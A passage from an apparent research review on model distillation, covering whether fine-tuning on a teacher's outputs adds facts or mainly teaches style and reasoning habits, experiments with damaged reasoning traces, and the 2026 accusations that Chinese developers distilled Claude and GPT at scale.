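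The results complicate the superficial alignment hypothesis as well. The group agrees that most knowledge comes from pretraining. But training on "maybe known" facts raised accuracy on other "maybe known" facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones, so the choice of examples affected how well the model used knowledge it already had. If fine-tuning taught only a format, both sets should have worked equally well. *Gradual Learning* (2024) also studies fine-tuning on partly mastered knowledge, and describes new facts as difficult for a model to learn and use after pretraining.

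### Guessing or forgetting

Schulman and Goldberg predicted that a student would guess when it didn't know an answer. Gekhman's group instead measured how often the model failed on facts it had known before fine-tuning. They counted those failures as hallucinations whether the model had forgotten the fact or still knew it but gave another answer. Learning thousands of unfamiliar facts may require larger changes to the model's weights, which could impair its recall of other facts without teaching it to guess.

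The group favours the habit as an explanation because the harm spread to other kinds of question. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places also lowered accuracy on who founded a company, though the effect was less than half as large. General damage to the weights could spread in the same way, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on guessing, the group took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the base model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At its peak, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were correct. The model trained on the original answers had answered every question and got 43.0% right. Over the whole test, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right ones fell from 43% to about 36%. The model had learned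 to decline questions on subjects absent from its training data, and it would have got most of those wrong. But a developer can only relabel the data this way after finding out what the base model knows, which took 170 attempts per fact.

Later and parallel studies further support the guessing account. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the Berkeley imitation study, found that a tuned model's answer to an unfamiliar question resembles the answers it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions. Ghosh and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models made some of their errors by reusing words from training answers on similar subjects where those words were wrong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become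 more probable even in unrelated contexts.

The study closest to imitation is *FLAME* (2024), in which Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from either a pretrained model working from memory or a version of it that could consult retrieved documents. The version with retrieval had more information, but Gekhman and colleagues report that it produced the less factual student. This result is expected under Schulman's argument when the teacher is better informed than the student. Gudibande and colleagues had reached the same practical conclusion in 2023, suggesting that developers may want to avoid imitating better models altogether.

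It is unclear how much of this applies to the ChatGPT copies of 2023. The Berkeley group trained for a single pass over its data, whereas the harm in Gekhman's experiment appeared only after five to ten. A fact that came up once in a long conversation probably did little to help or harm the student. The experiment also used only one model and answers of a few words, and Gekhman and colleagues say the results need checking on longer text. Meta's Llama 3 team still adopted the general lesson and tried to keep its tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

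### What the 6,000 questions taught LLaMA

Fine-tuning on 6,000 questions and answers from ChatGPT raised LLaMA-13B's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, which is puzzling if fine-tuning adds facts so slowly. Either the pairs happened to contain many of the tested facts, or they mainly taught the model to answer briefly and recall what it already knew.

LLaMA probably didn't learn many new facts from these pairs. It saw each pair once, and PaLM had learned few facts it didn't already know even after five passes. The training may also have been too short for the learning rate to reach its full value. If the Berkeley group used its usual settings and gave each pair its own place in a batch of 32, the run lasted 188 steps. The learning rate was set to rise for 1,000 steps, so it would have ended below a fifth of its full value.

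LLaMA had also very probably been trained on the answers already. Touvron and colleagues included Wikipedia, which contains the answers to Natural Questions, in its pretraining data. Their figures imply that the 13-billion-parameter model made about 1.7 passes over Wikipedia. Much of the rest of the data came from web pages, which they filtered to favour pages like those Wikipedia cites.

Most importantly, scores on this test can rise sharply with no new facts at all, as LLaMA-13B's did when its prompt included solved examples. *Llama 2* (2023) reports an even sharper rise for that model's successor:

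| Solved examples in the prompt | LLaMA-13B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 23.4 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 28.1 | 31.2 |
| 64 | 31.9 | 34.6 |

A single example raised Llama-2-13B's score by almost 12 points, and one question about one subject can't have supplied the answers to hundreds of others. The newer model did better than the older one with any number of examples, but worse with none. The score without examples evidently depends heavily on whether the model recognises what kind of answer the test requires.

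Gekhman's experiment used almost the same number of pairs and shows that fine-tuning can also have this effect. The model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still answered 37.5% of the test questions at its peak, although none of its fine-tuning data was about the people or places in the test. Based on the group's categories, the untuned model would have scored between 26% and 47% with four examples in the prompt, a range that includes the fine-tuned model's score.

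New facts might still explain some of LLaMA's gain. ChatGPT wrote the synthetic questions from real benchmark examples, and it may have reproduced other benchmark questions from its training data. Popular subjects such as Harry Potter could also appear in both the synthetic and test questions by chance. The Berkeley group removed duplicates within the synthetic set, but doesn't report comparing it with the test questions.

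To test whether ChatGPT's answers added knowledge, one could ask LLaMA-13B the same 6,000 questions with a few solved examples in the prompt, then fine-tune a fresh copy on its answers. These would have the same form as ChatGPT's but contain nothing LLaMA couldn't already produce. If this copy also scored 27, ChatGPT's knowledge would have contributed nothing. If it scored less, the difference would come from ChatGPT's better answers, which might have added new facts or taught the model to recall facts it already had. To separate these effects, one could sort the test questions by Gekhman's method and check whether the model trained on ChatGPT's answers improved on those LLaMA never answered correctly. In Gekhman's own tests, unknown facts contributed at most about one point to the total score, so nearly all seven points probably came from recall.

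### What it takes to add a fact

Further training may still add facts, since pretraining uses the same kind of loss and adds a great many. The difference seems to be how often a fact appears and in how many forms.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models, Part 3.1*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. They then taught the models to answer questions about some of the people and tested them on the others. With one biography per person, the models could memorise the text but answered less than 10% of the test questions correctly. With several biographies per person, which varied in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose above 95%. The varied text let the models store the same facts in a form they could use to answer questions. Gekhman's finding that PaLM eventually learned every unknown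 fact should therefore be treated with caution, since the group tested those facts only in the wording used for training.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) applied the principle to a pretrained model in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. They began with 265 articles and books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. A version of GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each document and wrote new passages about how they were related, producing 455 million tokens. The group then trained Llama 3 8B on these passages as if it were still in pretraining. Its score on multiple-choice questions about the documents, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with 51.3% for GPT-4. Training on the original documents alone gave no improvement.

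Text from a proprietary model can therefore teach a student model new facts. But GPT-4 was given the documents, whereas an imitator who wants a teacher's own knowledge has to prompt for it subject by subject. The method also needed about 350 tokens of generated text for every token in the original documents.

### How much text broad factual imitation would need

In *Physics of Language Models, Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a model stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if each fact appears 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter student could hold 26 billion bits. A teacher ten times as large that stored knowledge at the same rate would hold 260 billion bits, more than the student could store no matter how much text it was trained on.

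For a less ambitious goal, the amount of text is a tighter limit than the student's capacity. If a teacher knows ten million facts that the student lacks, storing each one might take around 30 bits, so all of them would fill only about 1% of the student's capacity. But if stating a fact takes 20 tokens, showing each one 100 times takes 20 billion tokens, and showing each one 1,000 times takes 200 billion.

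Yang's ratio of 350 rewritten tokens for each original token gives a similar figure. The Wikipedia text used to train LLaMA, in 20 languages, comes to roughly 26 billion tokens. If a student had failed to learn 1% of it, rewriting that part would take about 90 billion tokens.

Both calculations are rough, because the number of missing facts is invented and the storage measurements come from small models trained on artificial biographies. A developer could use less teacher text by repeating it, as long as each fact appeared in enough different forms. With ten versions of each fact, each shown ten or more times, ten million facts would need only 2 billion tokens from the teacher. That is still 13 times the size of the Berkeley group's largest imitation set, most of which wasn't about facts. Phi-4's 400 billion synthetic tokens exceed all of these estimates, but its developers designed them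 mainly to teach reasoning, and its score of 3.0 on SimpleQA suggests that volume alone doesn't transfer a teacher's factual knowledge.

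## Whether distilled reasoning is more than the form of reasoning

Student models learn facts slowly from a teacher's text, but they can learn to solve competition problems from very few reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on 920 of R1's traces more than tripled Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024. Each trace contains calculations, a sequence of steps that build on one another, and phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". Researchers have tested which of these the student learns from by damaging one part of the traces at a time and training students on the altered traces.

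### Damaging the traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with 4,618 mathematics traces that reached the right answer, all from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. They made damaged versions of this set, trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each, and tested the copies on four collections of competition problems.

Some versions damaged the content of individual steps. The group replaced a share of the digits with random ones, which can produce statements such as "1+1=3", or removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". It also trained one student on a similar number of traces that ended in wrong answers. Other versions damaged the structure. A second model split each trace into steps at each change of direction or self-check. The group then shuffled steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from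 other problems. It kept the final written solution in each example intact.

| Training data | Average score | Share of the normal gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 0% |
| Intact traces | 66.3 | 100% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 73% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | −424% |
| All reasoning phrases removed | 63.0 | 72% |
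| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 67% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 25% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 16% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | −5% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | −38% |
| 67% of steps replaced | 52.0 | −18% |
| All steps replaced | 44.5 | −79% |

The last column treats the improvement from intact traces, about 12 points, as the normal gain. (The paper gives 56.7 as the average before training, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.)

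Heavy damage to the structure removed most or all of the gain, while most kinds of damage to the content removed a third or less. Li and colleagues concluded that the content of individual steps has "minimal impact", which is a little too strong, since wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, about a quarter of the student's gain. However, a difference of about three points may be chance. The score was 62.3 with a fifth of the reasoning phrases removed, 65.9 with half removed and 63.0 with all removed. The traces with wrong answers may also have come from harder problems, which tend to make better training data.

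The digit results need a different explanation. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit appears in its place 37% of the time, because 30% of the digits are untouched and a tenth of the random replacements are right by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that learned these frequencies and always wrote the most probable digit would still write the right one. When every digit is random, the right one is no more common than the others, and the score collapses. Real training is messier because many earlier digits in the trace are also wrong. But random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, so this experiment doesn't show that a student could learn from traces with consistently wrong arithmetic.

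The students trained on damaged structure learned the form of reasoning without its function. The student trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The student trained on replaced steps sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". After training on examples with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used reasoning phrases 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much, but it solved no more problems. Length and vocabulary therefore can't explain the gain from intact examples. The student also needed examples in which each step followed from what came before.

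Correct solutions alone were not enough either. With every reasoning step deleted, the student trained only on final solutions and their explanations, and did worse than before training. Ordinary worked solutions from a public dataset also lowered its score, from 16.7 to 13.3 on AIME 2024 and from 84.8 to 70.4 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Much of what the student learns seems to come from the failed attempts and corrections that a finished solution leaves out.

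Li and colleagues also trained students with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that Ghosh and colleagues had found to teach little beyond style. With 7,000 of QwQ's traces, the LoRA student scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and the fully fine-tuned student scored 33.3%, a difference of two problems. With 17,000 traces, both scored 33.3%. Either students can learn more through LoRA than Ghosh and colleagues found, or learning something close to a style was enough to double the student's score.

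### Traces built to copy a pattern

Lippmann and Yang (2025) come closer to the second view in *Style over Substance: Distilled Language Models Reason via Stylistic Replication*. They identified patterns of structure and wording in successful reasoning traces, then built a synthetic dataset that reproduced them consistently. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) report in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that training on this dataset improved a student more than training on a stronger model's original traces did. According to a summary on Hugging Face, however, the performance was comparable, even when some of the patterns led to wrong answers.

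This is consistent with the shuffling experiment, because "style" here includes the structure of a trace as well as its wording. A synthetic trace that regularly states a plan, tries it and checks the result can still have its steps in a sensible order. Shuffling destroys that order but leaves the wording of each step unchanged. Both studies show that a student can benefit from traces with wrong answers, and that the teacher's particular solutions matter less than the way it works through a problem.

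### The teacher's vocabulary

Hu and colleagues trained the student on 920 of R1's traces, and it clearly picked up R1's way of writing. In its answers to AIME 2024, it often used "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", at rates close to R1's. Its base model and a model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning hardly used these words. The student and the reinforcement-learning model used ordinary mathematical words, such as "define" and "simplify", at similar rates.

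To find out whether it depended on those words, the group blocked it from producing the most distinctive ones:

| Test | Base | Student | Student with words blocked | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 50.3 | 75% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 52.9 | 38.0 | 67% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 84% |
| MATH500 | 70.1 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 91% |

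(The group's main results give the student 50.0 on AIME 2025, which would make the share there 71%.)

The student kept at least two-thirds of its gain on every test and lost more on the harder ones. It also got around the block. In one solution, it switched to Chinese in the middle of an English paragraph to write that there might be a better method, and later wrote "but wait" in Chinese. By GPT-4o's count, the student tried another approach 4.4 times per AIME 2024 answer with the block, compared with 7.9 times without it.

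Some of the lost points may come from these missing changes of direction. But the blocked list also included common words such as "but" and "me", and blocking those would make almost anything harder to write. Li and colleagues ran a gentler test by removing reasoning phrases from the training data, so the student never came to depend on them, and the loss was small enough to be due to chance. Together these results suggest that losing the word "wait" hurts a student less than losing the act of reconsidering.

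Some evidence of this also comes from inside the models. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared three of R1's students, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with their base models, using a method that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns, called features. Most features were common to student and base. Of those specific to the students, some were active when a student's output questioned its earlier reasoning and others when it checked a calculation.

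Suppressing such features made words like "wait" and "therefore" much less likely in the students but hardly affected the base models. Strengthening a single feature made a student check its answer to "What is 5-1?" several times. Distillation evidently changed the internal activity that leads to these words. But the suppression test measured only how likely the words were, so it can't show whether the same features help a student reach the right answer.

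### When a style is also a capability

In a chat answer, tone and correctness are largely separate, so the Berkeley group could show that its students had learned the tone without becoming more correct. In a long solution, a habit of writing can change the answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a student gets each one right 95% of the time. If it never checks its work, it solves about 60% of such problems. If it learns from a teacher to write "let me check that" after every step, and these checks find and fix half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and it solves about 78%. The student has gained no mathematical knowledge, and an observer could describe everything it learned as style.

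The same habit of checking can also do little to help the student. If the checks catch only one mistake in ten, the student solves 63% of the problems, and if they catch none, it writes more and still solves 60%. Its score may fall if it sometimes doubts a correct step and changes it. Splitting a problem into parts and trying another approach are likewise easy to recognise from their wording, but they help only if the student can carry them out.

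For these habits, a distilled student may therefore have learned style and capability at once, so it is misleading to ask which one it learned. The practical test is whether it gets more answers right, and still does when the problems change. This explanation also suggests that the benefit depends on what the student could already do, which fits the evidence for elicitation, but it is still incomplete. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, a later paper by Hu's group, points out that no framework yet explains why so little data can improve reasoning.

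### Empty copying

Some student models pick up the habits of reasoning without the benefit, which Yin and colleagues call "formalistic long-time thinking". In one of their examples, a distilled model working on a probability problem about people standing in a circle repeated part of a sentence about how to count positions until it ran out of space. Another model, asked to explain that it was studying computer science without using either word, kept introducing new ideas with "alternatively" and never gave an answer. A third got stuck in the same way while translating a one-line greeting from Chinese.

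The group attributes these failures both to small models' difficulty with long traces and to overthinking that the student inherits from the teacher. It tested the effect of length in a later training stage, where a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On English instructions, 22.4% of the model's outputs were ineffective when the preferred answers were long, compared with 4.0% when they were short. On AIME, the rate instead rose from 51.7% with long answers to 60.0% with short ones, so shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce failures. Length had no such effect in preliminary experiments with ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that imitating long traces is not the only cause.

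Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, looked for a subtler kind of empty copying. The first idiom in the title refers to someone who tried to copy how people walked in the city of Handan and forgot how to walk normally, and the second to a student who surpasses the teacher. They gave arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems to R1, six of its students and the students' instruction-tuned baselines, then compared how much each model wrote on a problem with how long people took to solve it.

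| Models | Correlation with human solving time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Students before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Students after distillation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer. Its students did this less well than either R1 or the baseline models. They also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as their baselines. The group concluded that the students had copied the length of R1's reasoning but not its ability to reason longer when a problem needs it.

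But the students also got more answers right. Their average on syllogisms, for example, rose from 83.9% to 96.4%. Matching human solving time measures how a model distributes its effort, and a model can do that badly and still reason better than before. The comparison with the baselines is also uneven, because the group counted only the reasoning trace for the students but the whole answer for the baselines.

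The group also claims that students lengthen their answers by a fixed factor however hard the problem is, which looks doubtful. Its formula compares averages for whole models, so it can't show how one model's answer lengths vary with difficulty. In Li and colleagues' experiment, distillation made answers about six times as long on MATH500, from 684 to 3,972 tokens, and about 19 times as long on the harder AIME 2024 problems, from 825 to 15,902. That student had a different teacher, but it had learned to write more when a problem was harder.

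Copied habits can also extend to a model's actions. In *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models acted as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company, using software tools to look up and change records. Completing a task requires certain tools, so the researchers paid particular attention to optional ones. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both completed an exchange request, but Claude first looked for the customer by email address, while GPT-5 skipped this step and searched by name and postcode.

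The group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 of Claude's task records and measured how closely its tool use resembled Claude's and R1's. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to R1, which was not used in the fine-tuning, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A more general measure of similarity rose for both, presumably because the student got better at the tasks or at least worked in a more standard way.

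Among publicly available models from other companies, Kimi-K2 in its thinking mode was the most similar to Claude. The two agreed on optional tools 82.6% of the time, slightly more than the 81.0% agreement between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. This similarity suggests but doesn't prove that Kimi-K2 was trained on Claude's outputs. The fine-tuning experiment is firmer evidence that a student model can pick up a teacher's habits from a few hundred examples. Some of those habits, such as running an extra search that doesn't change the outcome, are style in the ordinary sense, even though they are actions rather than words.

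### Small students and strong teachers

If a reasoning habit helps only a student that can carry it out, weaker students should gain less from the same traces. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 17,000 of R1's traces. Seven improved noticeably, but by different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B gained very little on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems. Before training, it had solved fewer than 10% of them even with eight attempts at each. Across the students, training helped about as much as giving the original model 2 to 16 attempts and keeping the best. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, showed a similar trend to Llama, so a student's size matters less than how close it already is to solving the problems.

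On easier problems, small students can gain the most. The results from Hu, Peng and colleagues show this for R1's own students, although the larger ones had little room left to improve:

| Student | Accuracy before distillation | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 69.3% | 77.7% | +8.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.3% | 89.2% | +7.9 |
| Llama 8B | 81.9% | 86.6% | +4.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 92.2% | 94.6% | +2.4 |
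| Qwen 32B | 94.0% | 95.5% | +1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 95.3% | 96.4% | +1.1 |

A strong teacher's style can be a problem in itself. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) finds that small models can do worse in mathematics after training on a stronger model's polished answers than after training on their own, even though a model judge rates the polished answers higher. It attributes this to a style of solution that small models find hard to learn, even when the logic is better. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, similarly argues that fine-tuning on another model's outputs can do harm by pushing a model into an unfamiliar way of reasoning that it is less good at. It reports that Qwen models stopped using their usual formatting for mathematics after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

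In both accounts, a model's style is part of how it works, so replacing that style can reduce its capability. They also help explain why a higher-quality answer is not always a better training example. An expert may skip steps that a beginner needs to write down, and a small student model that copies the shorter answer can lose the intermediate results it relied on.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay used this dependence on style to make a teacher harder to copy. They changed how the teacher wrote its reasoning while leaving most of its answers correct, and students from several model families learned less from the altered text. The harm was smaller for a stronger student and much smaller on multiple-choice questions. Some changes added detours as well as altering the wording, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. It still shows that two sets of mostly correct solutions can differ in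 how much they teach, which would be hard to explain if students learned only from the answers.

### Problems unlike the training data

A student that had memorised the form of R1's solutions might do well on familiar kinds of problem and fail on others. The 2025 HMMT contest is a useful test of this because it is newer than Qwen2.5 and Hu and colleagues trained their student only on AIME problems. The student solved 34.6% of the contest problems in a single attempt, while the base model solved 10.0% with eight attempts. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because the student solved more than three times as many problems with only about twice as many tokens (about 16,600 in its one attempt, against 7,800 in the base model's eight).

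The student also improved on science, which is further from its training data than HMMT's competition mathematics. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 34.9% to 60.0%, although it had trained on no science questions. Part of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the student started as a base model with no training as an assistant, and its initial score was only about 10 points above what random guessing would give if each question had four options. But the student also outscored every reinforcement-learning model in the comparison, which would not be expected if it had learned only the format.

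In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the student had already learned to follow instructions, so format should matter less, and the results outside competition mathematics and coding were mixed:

| Test | Before training | After 17,000 R1 traces | After 17,000 QwQ traces | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.1 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 49.4 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Following instructions | 78.7 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 42.5 |
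| School mathematics in several languages | 42.3 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 19.1 |

Training on QwQ's traces raised the MMLU score by four points, and training on R1's lowered it by one. Neither changed the school science score much. The student avoided most of QwQ's weakness at following instructions, so it wasn't just a copy of its teacher. But its score on school mathematics in several languages fell by about nine points, even though these problems are much easier than the ones it had trained on. A general improvement in mathematical reasoning should have raised that score. The student may have lost some of its ability in other languages, or applied a long English style of reasoning to questions that didn't need it.

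Student models can also fail when a familiar problem changes slightly. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues note that fine-tuned models are often brittle in this way, and argue that small models' gains in mathematics come more from imitating the format of solutions than from understanding them. That criticism is most convincing for tests that closely resemble the training data, and less so for new contests and science questions, where a student has to apply the teacher's habits without a solution to copy.

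## What large-scale distillation by rival developers shows

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the teacher's text, trained the student on it and measured what changed. The largest claims about imitation now concern models that companies trained in private. In 2026, US developers and the US government accused Chinese companies of acquiring frontier capability, meaning abilities close to those of the best models, by copying large amounts of output from Claude, GPT and other proprietary models. The accused companies do have strong models, but it is much harder to establish how much of that strength comes from copying.

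### The accusations and the denials

In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that US companies had developed. OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had gone beyond collecting reasoning traces and were combining generated text with large-scale cleaning and training on preferences between answers.

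Eleven days later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading of answers against a rubric, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
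| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision, and later Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps on their own |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the new model's answers, but the switch doesn't show how much its own model gained from them.

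The counts grew during the year. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the US think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba in the six weeks from 22 April. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives later figures from Anthropic of 151 million for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. SCSP cautions that the counts it cites are the provider's allegations and have not been independently verified.

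The strongest claim comes from a September joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, not a supplement to it. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But those are measures of effort, and a company can collect a great deal of text and gain little from it.

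Some of the advisory's details conflict. The agencies list 12 US models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, a month after R1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the period the agencies give. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as V3.2, which appeared in December 2025. In that case, much of the list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek built the original R1.

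Infobae reports that Alibaba used Claude's traces to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But the first Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models came out in February and March 2026, before the months in which Anthropic counted the 151 million exchanges in its charge against Alibaba. Alibaba may have collected other traces earlier, or fine-tuned models it had already released.

China's government rejected the allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if the US used them to contain Chinese AI, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who used to lead a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He saw the charge against Alibaba as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic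 has since also accused SenseTime.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with US officials in July, according to a Reuters report of 17 November, carried as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The report also describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows that the practice has spread from universities into industry. In one case, from The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Tom's Hardware cites a report that a US company, Thinking Machines, also used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. Few people on either side dispute that developers train on one another's outputs, and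 the relevant disagreement here is about how much it helps.

### How this differs from the copying of 2023

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is 1,000 to 2,700 times the size of the Berkeley group's largest imitation set. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would hold at least 1.5 trillion tokens, more than Meta used to pretrain LLaMA-13B. The amount of new text may be much smaller, since an agent's requests often repeat the earlier steps of a task.

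DeepSeek's reported use in February was small even by the standards of 2023. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges, fewer than the about 169,000 ShareGPT examples on which Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned LLaMA-13B. Lambert expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

The prompts are also more selective. Vicuna's developers took whatever ShareGPT's users asked, whereas MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. This resembles local imitation, the kind that worked best for the Berkeley group, on a very large scale. The narrow focus also limits what the students could have learned. A few hundred billion tokens could state ten million facts hundreds of times each, but prompts about repairing software would elicit few of those facts.

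The students start from much stronger base models. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. LLaMA-13B took about 7.8 × 10²² by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each training token, so Kimi K2.5 took roughly 75 times as much computation. A stronger base model already has more ability for examples to bring out, so a large improvement after training on Claude's text would be weak evidence that the ability came from Claude.

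In 2023, teacher models mostly supplied answers for student models to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model, the part of a reinforcement-learning system that scores a model's attempts. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts and can arrive at solutions the teacher never wrote. It also learns to produce whatever the grader overvalues, and model graders often overvalue style. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers during a live training run, so DeepSeek may only have been experimenting.

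### The sceptics' case

Olmo 3 used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considered a set ten times larger quite reasonable, so MiniMax and Moonshot could have put the text they copied to good use. A developer that has no training process of its own for some skill can gain a great deal from a strong teacher's examples. But Lambert didn't think copying was a crucial factor in the abilities these companies add after pretraining. Researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse, so finding out which data helps is a research problem. The best models also need reinforcement learning on their own outputs, which another model's text can't replace.

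*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, takes this argument further. Copied traces mainly give a model a "cold start", enough reasoning skill to solve some problems and earn its first rewards. Reinforcement learning then produces the large gains. A developer without a teacher model could sample many attempts from its own model, fine-tune it on the correct ones and repeat, though this would take more computing power. DeepSeek had already shown with an early version of R1 that reinforcement learning could start directly from a base model, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write solutions, as US companies do. The researcher says Zyphra distils from other models because this is much cheaper than hiring people.

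This argument is convincing about answers but less so about the rest of reinforcement learning, which also needs tasks and a way to score attempts. A proprietary model can supply both. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*) that distillation lets rivals extract capabilities that came from reinforcement learning. A cold start can also matter a lot, since models distilled from R1 beat models trained by reinforcement learning alone in DeepSeek's own comparison. But those were small models with a much stronger teacher, and a company whose model is already close to Claude has less to gain.

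Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to put a figure on the benefit. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu, another of the accused companies, did together. Could copying make up for a tenfold disadvantage? Epoch's tentative answer is that it might save several-fold but probably not ten. It draws on three comparisons:

- Distilling R1 into Qwen models was worth several times the pretraining computation on GPQA, and hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test.
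- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training process, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled, probably have several times fewer weights than the originals, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

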